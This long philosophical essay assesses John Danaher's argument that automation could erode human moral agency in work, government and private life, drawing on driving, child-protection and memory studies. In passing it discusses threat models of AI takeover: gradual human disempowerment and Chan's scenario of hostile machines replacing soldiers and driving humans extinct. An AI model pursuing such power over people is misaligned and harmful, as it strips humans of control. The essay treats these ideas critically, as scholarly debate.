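# Whether human agency lost to automation in one area of life can be recovered in others, and when such losses affect a whole civilisation

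## The objection that lost agency can be found elsewhere

When machines take over an activity, the people who used to do it lose an occasion to make decisions, take others into account and answer for the result. They may find other occasions. Philosophers of technology and, more recently, writers on AI governance debate whether they will, and whether they still could if machines took over many activities at once. An example by John Danaher, an academic at NUI Galway in Ireland, makes the dispute easier to follow.

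In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (*AI & Society*, 2019), Danaher considers the self-driving car. Human drivers gather information from the road, make sense of it and steer accordingly. Early cars only amplified what drivers could do. Collision alarms and cruise control then took over parts of the task, and the industry aims to take over all of it. The head of Google's project once said the company did not want steering wheels in its cars, because human drivers would be less safe. Driving also has a moral side. Drivers show concern for other road users, keep them safe and can make their journeys a little more pleasant, for instance by slowing down for a nervous cyclist. In a car without a steering wheel, the passengers do none of this.

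This loss alone does not much trouble Danaher. Driving is only one domain, or area of life in which people can exercise agency. Others include paid work, public decision-making and private life. People who lose agency in one domain can discover or recover it in another. He even allows that the loss could benefit agency in the other domains overall. He does not say how, but the obvious way is by freeing time. A commuter who no longer has to watch the road for an hour could spend it phoning a lonely parent or reading the papers before a school board meeting.

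Danaher considers the objection that people can find lost agency elsewhere, which any general worry about automation and agency has to answer. He replies that the loss affects a whole civilisation only if it threatens "all the major outlets" for moral agency, where an outlet is a domain considered as an opportunity to exercise that agency. He concedes only that people can recover agency elsewhere. The commuter may equally well spend the hour watching videos, and the example doesn't show which is more common.

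### Moral agents and moral patients

Danaher defines an agent as any being that can take in information about its surroundings, use it to form goals and plans, and act on those plans. A moral agent can also take responsibility for what it does, which requires at least some understanding of moral rules and values and some ability to regulate its conduct by them. Philosophers disagree about whether moral agency requires more, such as free will or consciousness. Danaher leaves that open because he needs to assume only that humans are capable of moral agency.

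A moral patient is a being to whom others owe moral duties, and who can suffer harm and enjoy benefits, but who does not take charge of the moral content of its own life. Many animals are moral patients, while adult humans are both agents and patients. Danaher warns of a crisis of moral patiency, in which people mostly receive benefits and seldom act. *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity* (Chan, 2020), a short reply, calls this condition moral passivity. Danaher had considered that term but rejected it because describing people only as active or passive hides the link between agency and the values of a liberal society.

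Danaher admits that it is odd to speak of losing agency, since philosophers usually treat agency and patiency as statuses that a being either has or lacks. He agrees that robots cannot take away anyone's status as a moral agent, but he thinks that agency can also increase and decrease. The capacities behind it differ between people and between stages of life. A small child understands less and can do less than an adult, but is just as able to suffer. People also differ in how willing they are to use these capacities. His example is a philosophy student who reads Peter Singer on effective altruism, examines the arguments closely, finds them sound and makes it her life's mission to do the most good through her giving. She displays her agency to the highest degree. Someone who lets others arrange everything is also a moral agent, but displays very little agency.

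Danaher calls this usage non-standard, but it has a close parallel in the literature on autonomy, which concerns governing oneself in general rather than responding to moral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible and independent person, from ideal autonomy, which few people may ever achieve. It also reports the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between the capacity to govern oneself and the condition of doing so. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), an agent who exercises the capacity effectively is in that condition. Autonomy can also be local, since some addicted smokers are autonomous people who cannot govern this one habit. It therefore makes sense to ask about self-government one domain at a time, as Danaher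 does with agency.

In a footnote, Danaher compares moral agency to a muscle that must be exercised or it will atrophy. The comparison implies more than his main claim requires, which is that robots will suppress people's agency by reducing their need and desire to express it. If that is all that happens, the objection is plausible, because people still have their agency and can use it in other areas of life. But an atrophied muscle is weak in every task. If disuse weakens agency in the same way, people who stop exercising it in one area may have less of it to use in others.

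### Three things that "losing agency" can mean

"Lost agency" can refer to three different losses, all of which can be illustrated with cars. People can lose the *capacity* for moral agency, which is the ability to understand moral reasons, act on them and take responsibility. They can keep that capacity but *exercise* it less. Or they can lose *influence*, which is their power, alone or together, to change what institutions do.

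The first issue is capacity. In *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed sixty Australian drivers by telephone, aged 19 to 78, whose cars had features such as adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping and reversing cameras. Some felt they had become worse at parking, braking or steering, and several noticed it when they got into a car without the aids. One man said that his wife, given a loan car with no reversing camera, could no longer reverse-park as she used to.

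These are people's untested impressions of their own driving, and such impressions can be badly wrong. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes an experiment at Macquarie University in which people drove about six kilometres in a simulator, in automated or non-automated mode. Those in automated mode rated their situational awareness higher, yet they travelled further before reacting to hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. That is a drop in attention while the automation is running. Showing a lasting loss of capacity would require testing the same drivers after they had gone back to driving by hand.

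More importantly, driving skill is only part of what a moral agent needs on the road. A driver who has forgotten how to reverse-park still understands why she should not block a wheelchair ramp. The skill does matter morally, since a driver who brakes too late can hit a pedestrian however much she cares about his safety. But it applies only to driving, and losing it does not worsen how she treats her colleagues or her children. The driving studies therefore offer some evidence that capacities fade with disuse, but very little that moral capacity as a whole does.

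People can exercise less agency without losing any capacity for it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, its busiest month in the state, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Nobody exercised care at the wheel on any of those rides, and no passenger became less able to do so by sitting in the back.

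These figures don't measure how many occasions for agency people have lost. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Passengers who would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi would not have driven themselves. In their case the taxi driver loses the occasion, and because driving was also the driver's job, a single change affects two domains.

Over the same distance in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the company's benchmark for human drivers, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Other road users are therefore better protected, which is the purpose of careful driving, although nobody in the car is being careful. Someone who takes the safety of cyclists seriously may decide to stop driving for that reason. That decision is itself an exercise of moral agency, but she makes it once, whereas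 driving would have required her to exercise that agency at every junction. It is not obvious how to weigh one against the other.

People can lose influence over the automation of driving even while they still drive. In January 2026 the board of San Diego's transit system voted 12 to 1 to urge California's legislature and governor to restore cities' right to decide whether to allow driverless vehicles (KPBS, *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego*, 2026). By September Waymo had opened to the public in San Diego, one of 14 cities where it then operated (Holt, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, 2026). San Diego's residents kept their cars and licences, and the board members exercised their agency by debating and voting, but they had no power to decide whether driverless vehicles could operate in the city.

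In February 2026, by contrast, New York's governor withdrew a proposal to permit commercial robotaxis in the state, and on 31 March New York City's pilot of eight Waymo cars expired, according to *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026). A New Yorker who never drives may still have more say over driverless cars, through the officials she votes for, than a San Diegan who drives to work every day.

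The San Diego case supports only limited conclusions. The city was divided (its mayor welcomed Waymo), and the board was powerless because of how California divides legal authority between the state and its cities. No machine had replaced anyone in the decision. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes federal, state and local governments still contesting who writes the rules, while companies lobby hard and trade unions defeat bills in many states. People have plenty of influence over this technology, even if they hold it unequally. The case shows that influence and the exercise of agency do not always occur together, but leaves open whether automation itself separates them.

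The objection is much more convincing for some of these losses than for others. If people merely exercise their agency less in one domain, they can exercise it more in another. Coaching a youth team, for example, might well replace the agency they used to exercise by driving considerately. If they lose a capacity, whether they can make up for it depends on how specific it was. Lost influence is the hardest to make up for, since a town that has no say over its streets does not regain it when its residents become better neighbours.

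### Two senses of a civilisation-level loss

Danaher says that his argument has "civilization-level significance", by which he means damage to a civilisation's founding values. He gives three reasons for counting moral agency among them. The tradition of virtue ethics that began with the ancient Greeks holds that a good life consists in developing traits such as courage and honesty, which belong to agents. Liberal democracies forbid the state to coerce citizens, and grant them rights to liberty, because they presuppose that citizens can act as moral agents. And much of what people call moral progress has been a struggle to make people recognise the agency they had denied to others, above all to slaves and women. On this account, a society could be safe, rich and well run and still suffer a civilisation-level loss. Danaher says that he does not expect extinction, and that people would passively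 enjoy the benefits of the technology.

The other sense concerns collective control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry that people will gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them. By the end, humanity would be disempowered, which they define as being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They think this could plausibly end in human extinction or something similar.

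At least in principle, either loss could occur without the other. A population might leave nearly every decision to machines while its institutions still responded to its wishes and would change course if it asked. Danaher's values would then be under threat, although collective control would survive. People might also be busy with their families, congregations and local charities in a country whose economy and government no longer responded to anything they wanted. They would be exercising their moral agency vigorously, but would have lost control of their civilisation.

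### The positions and what divides them

There are three main positions on what happens when people lose agency in one area of life. Danaher holds that automation is reaching work, government and private life at the same time, so people who lose agency in one of them will be losing it in the others too. One could object that people who lose agency in one area take up other activities in which they act just as responsibly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses spread between institutions, because people who lose influence over the economy lose some influence over culture and the state as a result.

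All three positions are compatible with what Danaher grants about the car. They disagree about whether agency in one area can substitute for agency in another, or whether some kinds have no substitute. They also disagree on two factual questions: what people do with their lives when they lose their work or their control over it, and how far automation has reached into work and government. In a separate dispute about private life, Chan objects that Danaher has shown only that people will feel tempted to leave their personal decisions to AI assistants, not that most will do so. Because the positions do not all concern the same kind of loss, it is also unclear what would turn a number of separate losses into a loss for a civilisation.

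## Danaher's argument that the main outlets are closing together

Having conceded that people can recover agency elsewhere, Danaher has to show that several outlets are narrowing at the same time. His paper, which went online in 2017 and appeared in print two years later, has a short argument at its core:

1. Whatever threatens to suppress moral agency also threatens some of the values on which our civilisation rests.
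2. Given where robotics and AI are heading, there is good reason to expect them to suppress moral agency.
3. So there is good reason to expect them to threaten those values.

Premise 1 depends on moral agency being as basic to liberal societies as Danaher says, and on what "suppress" means. Since the driverless car alone is not enough, he must mean suppression in most of the places where people act as moral agents. "Suppress" has to mean the same in premise 2, or the conclusion doesn't follow.

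Premise 2 therefore holds only if automation goes far in each domain Danaher discusses, if people exercise less agency there as a result, if they do not make up for the loss elsewhere, and if those domains contain nearly all the major outlets for agency. He argues for most of these conditions but assumes the last.

Danaher expects suppression because engineers design robots and AI either to support the abilities behind human agency or to take them over. A better scanner gives a doctor more information when she advises a patient, but software that chooses the treatment leaves her less to decide.

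Danaher uses two satires to introduce the idea that people could lose the will to act because machines serve them well. In an episode of the cartoon *Futurama*, a teenager with a robot copy of Marilyn Monroe no longer wants to earn money, or to cross the street to see a girl who has invited him over. In the film *WALL-E*, robots carry people around a spaceship on motorised chairs and supply them with junk food and entertainment. Danaher rejects the *Futurama* argument as it stands, since people don't make art and science only to win partners, but he accepts the wider point about losing the will to act.

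### Work and the basic income

Danaher defines technological unemployment as long-term joblessness that results directly from advances in robotics and AI. People have feared it at least since the industrial revolution, but so far workers have found other jobs. He thinks this time may be different because the internet lets a handful of firms capture whole markets with few employees, and because machines now improve faster than people can retrain. Firms seeking profit will prefer even a robot that is no better at a job than a person, because it doesn't tire and needs less. He expects the number of workers to fall massively, though not to zero, and leaves the detailed case to the writers he cites.

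Danaher himself is concerned with what people lose besides wages when their work is automated. At work people meet one another's needs, provide for their families, develop virtues and often find meaning. A district nurse who notices that a patient has stopped eating and rings his daughter is acting as a moral agent, and she does so because her job takes her to his home.

For this reason Danaher doubts that a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work, would be enough. He grants that it would relieve some of the hardship, but calls it "in some ways, an agency-denying solution". People would no longer earn a living by producing something of value. They would become more like moral patients, to whom someone else gives an income.

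Danaher is right about where the money would come from, but we can infer little from that about what people would do with it. A retired teacher on a pension may spend her week running a literacy class. The philosophy student in Danaher's example could give away part of a basic income as deliberately as part of a salary. He also admits that the need to earn a living can compromise agency, and a basic income would ease that pressure. Someone who could live without her job could risk dismissal by refusing to mislead customers. But a basic income would not replace the occasions for agency that a job supplied, such as the nurse's work in the patient's kitchen.

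Danaher accepts that technological unemployment could even enhance people's agency by freeing them to exercise it where it matters more. But this works only if those outlets are safe from automation.

### Government and the rubber stamp

Danaher first considers politics. He writes that it would be wonderful if people who had lost their jobs could use their freedom to improve their countries' political and legal institutions. He says this was in many ways the moral ideal of the ancient Greeks. But he thinks algorithms are hindering this too. Governments already use data mining to find likely tax cheats and facial recognition to detect fraud. They have little choice because the modern world is so complex. Human regulators, for example, can't keep up with high-frequency traders on Wall Street without machines of their own.

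Danaher predicts that algorithms in public administration will leave officials with little agency, even if voters still want human politicians and officials and the algorithms are meant only to inform them. Suppose an algorithm recommends that an official deny someone welfare because the claim may be fraudulent. If the official does not understand the basis of the recommendation, and is not inclined or able to question it, he is "little more than a 'rubber stamp'". He still exercises some minimal agency by going along with it, but he has not weighed the case himself. At best, Danaher thinks, an elite of programmers will keep a meaningful role, and at worst their own creations will surpass them too.

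His earlier paper, *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), explains why officials might be unable to question such systems. Companies protect their algorithms as trade secrets, and governments hide theirs so people can't game them. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, often in a form their programmers can't interpret. Each new algorithm is also built on top of others by different teams, so hardly anyone could follow the whole. Danaher thinks a law requiring human review doesn't solve this, because reviewers can't assess systems they don't understand, and if experts have to explain the systems to them, power passes to the experts.

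Experiments give mixed evidence on whether officials defer in this way. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, describes people who defer too much and miss errors they had the information to catch. It also describes people who discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it still outperforms the human alternative. Deference also has causes other than opacity. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions officials who lack the time, context or skills to judge a case, and others who follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. An official with four minutes per file may well approve whatever a program recommends, even if the program is perfectly transparent.

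The most informative test comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in an American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk of a child's removal to foster care. They looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions but did not follow it mechanically, and investigations of children with high scores did not increase. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led the teams to consider matters it did not cover, such as family structure and recent changes at home. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose scores the teams could consult, and Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams probably did better than the score would have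 done alone.

The trial shows that officials can use an algorithm without surrendering their judgement to it, but the county had avoided nearly everything that worries Danaher. The tool was a fairly simple statistical model that used records the social workers could already read. Consulting it was voluntary, and the social workers discussed each case as a group. The trial doesn't show what officials would do with an algorithm they couldn't understand.

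Much the same is true of the courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research, most of it American, on scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date. It finds that judges often override the scores, which have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Most of these tools also rely on old statistical methods. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, uses nine factors with rounded weights. COMPAS is harder to inspect, mainly because the company behind it discloses little. The scores also only predict behaviour, so a judge who accepts that a man has a 40% chance of reoffending must still decide how much weight to give to deterrence and retribution.

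Danaher's prediction is more plausible where second-guessing the machine makes the results worse. *The Threat of Algocracy* gives the example of chess in the early 2010s, when teams of a human and a computer played the best games. Top-ranked players could handicap such a team because they were too inclined to overrule the computer. If the same became true of detecting welfare fraud, a conscientious agency would discourage its staff from overruling the software, deliberately making them rubber stamps to get better results.

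The person whose claim is refused may also lose something. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if human experts agree that the machine decided correctly. Someone who just clicks "approve" hardly owns it. This injustice to the person affected is separate from the question of whether officials or citizens still exercise agency.

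The rubber-stamp claim also does not fully support Danaher's conclusion. The people who were supposed to find a new outlet in politics were citizens who had lost their jobs, whereas an official who processes welfare claims loses agency while still employed. A redundant accountant can still campaign for a fairer welfare system, and the use of the software is a new issue she can raise.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher partly fills this gap by arguing that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, treats this argument as the leading example of the case against rule by algorithm. On this view, a program that selects taxpayers for audit on grounds nobody can explain gives citizens no reasoning they can dispute. That would narrow the political outlet considerably but not close it, since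 citizens could still argue about whether the tax office should use the program at all, much as San Diego's transit board argued about driverless cars.

### Private life as the last outlet

Danaher says that if people lost both work and politics, they would still have their personal lives. They could pursue intellectual pleasures, get fit, form meaningful relationships and make art. Their opportunities would be more limited, but their agency there "could flourish".

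Danaher sees only "some sliver of hope" in this, because people are starting to leave personal decisions to AI assistants. Algorithms match them with romantic partners, and smart devices motivate, cajole and reward them for looking after their health. He accepts that some agency remains here, but worries that people outsource the hard thinking that would have helped them develop courage and perseverance and understand their own reasons for acting. He adds that sex robots may make matters worse.

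Danaher gives this trend a single paragraph, although the whole argument depends on it, and his examples are weaker than the welfare case. A runner who follows a training schedule set by her watch still has to get out of bed on a rainy morning. Chan's objection about temptation applies here.

Danaher soon took a milder view. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), he argues that losing the ability to do one task is a general problem only if the loss spreads to other abilities, or if the task is especially valuable in itself. His bank's software now tracks his spending, a task he found mind-numbingly boring and did badly, and he thinks he is better off for it. He warns against "a narrative of helplessness", because nobody has to use these assistants and people can judge for themselves whether their choices have made them happy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that assistants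 will close the last outlet.

### What remains if one trend fails

Because Danaher accepts that people can retreat from one domain to the next, his conclusion depends on all three trends. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 70% chance of going far enough to close its domain. If the trends were independent, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Dependence between them could put that chance anywhere from 10% to 70%.

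The higher part of that range seems more likely, because better AI would advance all three trends. Trying to block one trend might also speed up another. For example, *The Threat of Algocracy* considers giving each citizen a personal AI that would explain the government's algorithms. Danaher fears that this would "hasten our path to moral patiency", since people would receive their assistants' wisdom without understanding much themselves.

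Danaher claims only that there is good reason to expect a threat, and even a one-in-three chance of such a loss would be worth worrying about. But strong evidence for just one of the trends, such as a wave of layoffs, would not establish that threat.

On Danaher's account, most of the crisis disappears if private life remains an outlet for agency. People would lose their jobs and much of their role in government, but they would have more time for everything else, and he concedes that their agency might flourish there.

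If people can still exercise agency in politics but not in private life, they recover less of the agency they lost to automation. Anyone can campaign, but a town has a limited number of council seats, and most people seem unlikely to spend as many hours on public affairs as they would on a full-time job.

Danaher's argument still has force if mass unemployment never arrives, because automation can leave people in any job with little to decide. He describes Amazon warehouses where software assigns each product to whatever shelf has space and then plots a route for the worker who collects it. The workers can't find anything without the software. Claims handlers and loan officers might likewise keep their salaries but lose most of the judgement their work once involved. People who still work full-time also gain no free hours to spend on politics or their families, which removes one reply to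 Danaher.

### Outlets that the three domains leave out

Danaher hardly mentions some of the activities in which people take the most responsibility for others. A woman who looks after her father through his dementia, for example, may have to decide when he can no longer live alone, and to choose between his safety and his wishes. An AI assistant can remind her about his tablets and compare care homes, but it can't lift him out of the bath. Even if she had a robot that could, she would still have to decide whether a machine should wash him.

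Friendship is hard to delegate for another reason. *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* discusses the writer Evan Selinger's criticism of apps that send affectionate messages automatically. Danaher agrees that some messages matter because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment. Part of the point of writing to a bereaved friend is finding the words oneself, so having an assistant write the message is not the same act. Much of religious life is also hard to delegate, because software can draft a sermon but can't fast or repent for a believer.

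Volunteering falls outside paid work and government, and is only loosely part of private life. Automating a food bank would bring little profit, but automation could still close it indirectly by making food so cheap that nobody went hungry. The volunteers would no longer be needed there, but they would have little reason to object. They would also find other people to help, since cheap food does not relieve loneliness or grief.

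Danaher could reply that his list is complete because private life includes everything outside work and government. But then his evidence is thin, because we can learn very little about care, worship or friendship from dating apps and fitness trackers. If private life means only the kinds of activity for which he gives evidence, he has left out several major outlets. Either way, he has not shown that "all the major outlets" are narrowing.

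### Would hostile machines change the argument?

Chan raises a different problem, which is that the machines might turn against people. Machines able to replace all human workers could also replace police officers and soldiers, so they would be able to attack. If they were unfriendly, they would have little reason to keep humans in comfort, since humans would be useless to them and would compete with them for resources. People would then exercise their moral agency by fighting back, and if they lost, humanity would die out rather than become passive.

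He adds that Danaher can't simply assume the machines will be friendly. A system intelligent and creative enough to replace managers and political leaders might also be able to consider other aims, including hostile ones. On this view, machines that could never become unfriendly may not be intelligent enough to put everyone out of work.

Chan's objection does little damage to Danaher's argument. Chan has in mind machines that replace everyone, whereas Danaher predicts a massive reduction in human workers, which many specialised systems could bring about without any of them choosing its own aims. More importantly, a robot attack would be another way for things to go badly. If the chance of an attack were one in ten, there would still be a nine in ten chance of a future without one, and Danaher's reasons for worrying about such a future would be unaffected. He wants to show that even benign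 machines could do serious harm. The objection does count against Danaher's claim that the trends he describes will not lead to extinction, which he gives no argument for.

People can also resist machines that are not attacking them, which is more awkward for Danaher's argument. Workers who expect to lose their jobs can strike, lobby and vote, and trade unions have already defeated robotaxi bills in many American states. If automation at work provokes enough of this resistance, it will give people new opportunities to exercise their agency in politics, at least for a time.

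### The forces behind the trends

At the end of his paper, Danaher considers a similar objection, that he seems to assume technology is beyond human control when people can shape it. He would like to agree, and hopes his argument will be a "self-undermining prophecy", a warning that helps to prevent what it predicts. But he thinks the trends come from forces that are to a considerable extent "larger and more powerful than us". Firms automate because it is profitable. Governments want administration to be efficient, accurate and cheap, and need machines to cope with a complex world. In private life, psychological biases make people more willing to let AI decide for them.

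The pressure on governments to automate may be the hardest to resist, because the reasons for it are good. As *The Threat of Algocracy* points out, understaffed tax agencies could use algorithms to catch more evasion and so pay for public services. Danaher also reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher doesn't fully endorse it, since programmers can build their own biases into the software. Still, voters in full control of their institutions might approve each of these systems on its merits and end up with a government that none of them understood.

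People steer technology largely through politics, which is one of the domains Danaher expects to narrow, so they can use it to protect the others only while it remains open. This lends some support to his closing advice that those who value agency "need to exercise it now". Politics therefore matters more to his argument than the number of people active in it would suggest. A society with open politics could slow automation at work or restrict AI assistants. If only private life stayed open, people might exercise plenty of agency at home, but they would have much less power to reopen work and politics.

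## The case that agency moves to other activities

Danaher also wrote one of the most hopeful accounts of life after work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), published in the same year as the printed version of his paper on moral patiency, he argues that people should welcome the end of paid work and describes how they could flourish without it.

The claim that agency moves to other activities has two parts. The first is that people use the time, attention or effort that automation frees in one domain for activities in another. The second is that the agency they gain there makes up for the agency they lost. A commuter who plays chess on her phone while her car drives itself has redirected an hour, but it is harder to say whether the chess makes up for the agency she exercised when she drove and watched for cyclists.

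### Work can suppress agency too

Danaher defines work as doing something for an economic reward, or in the hope of one. On this definition, work is a condition under which people do things, rather than a particular activity. Pruning roses is work if a man does it for a wage, but not if he does it as a favour to his neighbour. Danaher can therefore criticise work without criticising activities people are paid for, such as nursing or teaching.

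In an interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast (Carroll, 2020), John Danaher makes five complaints about work. It dominates people's lives and limits their freedom of choice. Firms increasingly hand tasks to contractors and gig workers, who have less security. Only a minority get good pay and interesting tasks. Worry about staying employable takes over people's free time, and he describes a 12-year-old boy in Britain who took extra classes mainly because they would look good on his CV. Finally, Gallup's surveys of the global workforce keep finding that most people are dissatisfied with their work.

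Workers can't easily fix this individually. The chapter *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) describes a collective action problem in which taking a job is usually sensible for each person, but when everyone does so, the resulting pattern of employment is bad for most of them. Danaher does not claim that contented workers are deluded. He admits to Carroll that he would feel the loss of his own job keenly, and that academics are among those most attached to the present system.

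The argument is strong for some jobs when applied to moral agency. A call-centre worker may know that a cheaper tariff would suit the pensioner on the line, but her script doesn't allow her to mention it. She understands the moral reason but can't act on it without risking her income. If a machine takes over the calls and she still has an income, she loses very little agency. A Boston Review essay that discusses *After Work*, a book by Helen Hester and Nick Srnicek, calls this kind of work "caged agency". Hester and Srnicek don't object to effort itself. Members of WomanShare, a lesbian separatist community in Oregon, did hard farm labour, and the essay argues that even drudgery had meaning for them because it served a project they had freely joined.

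Danaher's book keeps the warning from his earlier paper but responds to it differently. The paper treats work as an important outlet for moral agency, though it allows that losing work could enhance agency if other outlets stayed open. The book lists five ways that automating technologies threaten human flourishing: they block achievement, make the world more opaque, distract people, manipulate them, and turn them into moral patients. The paper ends by urging people to exercise their agency while they can, whereas the book looks for a way of life that could survive the automation of nearly everything useful.

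He needs one because of what the chapter calls a paradox. Machines capable enough to end most paid work will also displace people from scientific discovery and from charitable work that relieves suffering. The call-centre worker may lose her job, offer to help a debt advice charity, and find that software already gives better advice than she could. So the case against work shows that losing a job can remove an obstacle to moral agency, but not that she will find anything morally serious to do next.

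Work may also connect people better than freely chosen activities do. The philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty, in Farsight's *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away*, says people need work partly because it binds societies and communities together. A hospital porter deals every day with patients and colleagues he would never have picked as friends. If he could choose all his company, he might choose people like himself and get less practice in being patient with others.

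Danaher's general answer to such worries starts from a list, taken from two other philosophers, of four things besides money that people get from work: mastery of a skill, a community, a chance to contribute to society, and recognition. He doubts that work is the only source of any of them. He is plainly right about mastery and community, since a good amateur choir offers both. Contribution is the harder case, because it depends on other people still needing something.

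### Attention that delegation frees

Even people who keep their jobs might gain agency by handing tasks to machines, if this leaves them more attention for everything else. The best-known experimental support is *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (Storm and Stone, 2015), which tested whether saving one file on a computer helps people remember the next.

*The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, Stone and Storm's manuscript of the same research, describes the procedure. Twenty students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, each completed six rounds. In every round, a student studied a file of ten common nouns for 20 seconds, then either saved it to a folder or just closed it. The student then studied a second list of ten nouns for 20 seconds, counted backwards in threes for another 20 seconds, and recited as many words from the second list as possible. Students who had saved the first list could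 reread it before being tested on it. On average, students recalled 43% of the second list after saving the first and 33% after closing it without saving, a difference of one word in ten (95% confidence interval 3 to 17 percentage points).

Two further experiments found that saving one list of words helped students remember the next only when the saved files were reliable and the first list was long enough to be a burden. In one, 48 students studied lists of eight words, and all were told that saving sometimes failed. For half of them, the saved files always opened, and they recalled 39% of the second list after saving the first, against 30% without saving. The other half got an error message whenever they tried to reopen a file, and they recalled 35% either way. In the other experiment, with 40 students, saving raised recall of the second list from 30% to 44% when the first list had eight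 words. When the first list had two words, recall was 48% with saving and 49% without.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the effect for material of this kind. Runge, Frings and Tempel (2019), in *Saving-enhanced performance*, found that people also did better at arithmetic after saving a word list. In *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2020), they replicated the memory effect in three more experiments and extended it to motor material. They also found signs that people took in the new material better, and in one experiment saving made the old material harder to recall. Fellers and Storm (2024), in *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset*, showed that people can benefit without saving everything.

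The effect does not extend easily to ordinary phone use. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments in which 892 students looked at works of art and took screenshots of some of them. Taking screenshots clearly damaged their memory of the pictures and brought no consistent benefit. The students did no better at arithmetic afterwards, and they remembered a second set of art slightly better only in one version of the experiment, under lenient marking. This is not a failed replication, because the experiments used pictures instead of words, looked for later benefits by comparing different groups of people, and mostly did not ask students to memorise anything. But Fabrizio and colleagues suspect that taking a screenshot makes people pay less attention to the whole experience. If delegation often works this way, it reduces attention without freeing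 any for other activities.

These findings provide very little evidence about moral agency. The students used their spare capacity on a second list because an experimenter gave them one. The researchers measured the benefit within a minute or so and did not check whether the students became more considerate. A closer test would be to give some district nurses software that writes up their visits, then count how often they notice that a patient has stopped eating.

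Such a trial might well succeed, but two things could make it fail. Storm and Stone's students gained only when they could stop thinking about the first list, and a nurse who has to answer for what the software writes can't do that. She must either keep checking it, which uses up the attention she has gained, or trust it and give up some of her responsibility for the record. Her employer may also fill the time she saves with more visits. Similarly, Boston Review reports from *After Work* that full-time housewives in the 1960s did 55 hours of housework a week, three more than in 1924, despite far better machines, because people came to expect cleaner homes.

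People can also lose the skills they delegate, which matters most if they later have to check the machine's results. Still, much of what people delegate is not worth their attention, and a person who forgets how to format invoices has lost nothing she needs as a moral agent.

### Directing machines instead of doing the task

When machines carry out a task, people may still decide what goals the machines should serve. An official who sets the minimum distance that a city's driverless cars must keep from bicycles looks after all the cyclists there, whereas a driver can look after only those she passes. The official has to weigh the cyclists' safety against the convenience of other road users, and he can take responsibility for the result. This is more demanding than driving in one respect, because he has to justify a general rule, which a driver rarely has to do.

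Agency can also move to other activities on a small scale. Suppose a retired engineer wants to organise flood relief in her valley. With machines to draw up rotas, translate leaflets and track supplies, she can take on a project that used to need a full office staff. She does much less of the labour but makes more of the morally difficult decisions, such as which villages to help first and what to tell people in the villages that must wait.

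Directing machines counts as agency only if the director can judge what they do. Someone who types a goal and then approves a plan she can't assess has become the rubber stamp Danaher describes. The child-protection teams that Grimon and Mills studied avoided this because they knew things about the families that the score didn't include. As machines improve, human directors may have less to add. In chess teams that paired people with programs, the people contributed less and less as the programs grew stronger.

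If each director oversees machines that do the work of *k* workers, and total output grows by a factor of *g*, then *g*/*k* of the old workforce can become directors. If an insurance firm has 100 claims handlers, and one person can direct machines that do the work of ten, the firm needs ten directors, or twenty if cheaper claims handling doubles the business. All 100 could become directors only if the business grew tenfold. More powerful machines give each director more responsibility but reduce the number of directors needed for a given amount of work.

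Rising demand can offset this, and often has in the past, when workers moved into new tasks that complemented the machines. Danaher doubts that it always will. He cites research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on American labour markets between 1990 and 2007, which found that each robot a company installed displaced three to six workers, with a net loss of jobs even after counting those in other industries. The research covered industrial robots, so its figures don't show how many people could direct today's AI systems, but they are a reason not to assume that there will be as many new roles as old ones.

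Carroll suggests that pop stars, at least, will keep their jobs. Danaher replies that this is no comfort, because most people could never get such jobs. Being in charge of machines could also become a job for the few, like the role in government that Danaher leaves to an elite of programmers. But this is too gloomy a view of unpaid activity. An insurer has a limited number of claims, while there is no set limit on how many people can start a flood-relief group or a local history archive. How many will do so depends on how much other people still need from them and whether they have access to good machines.

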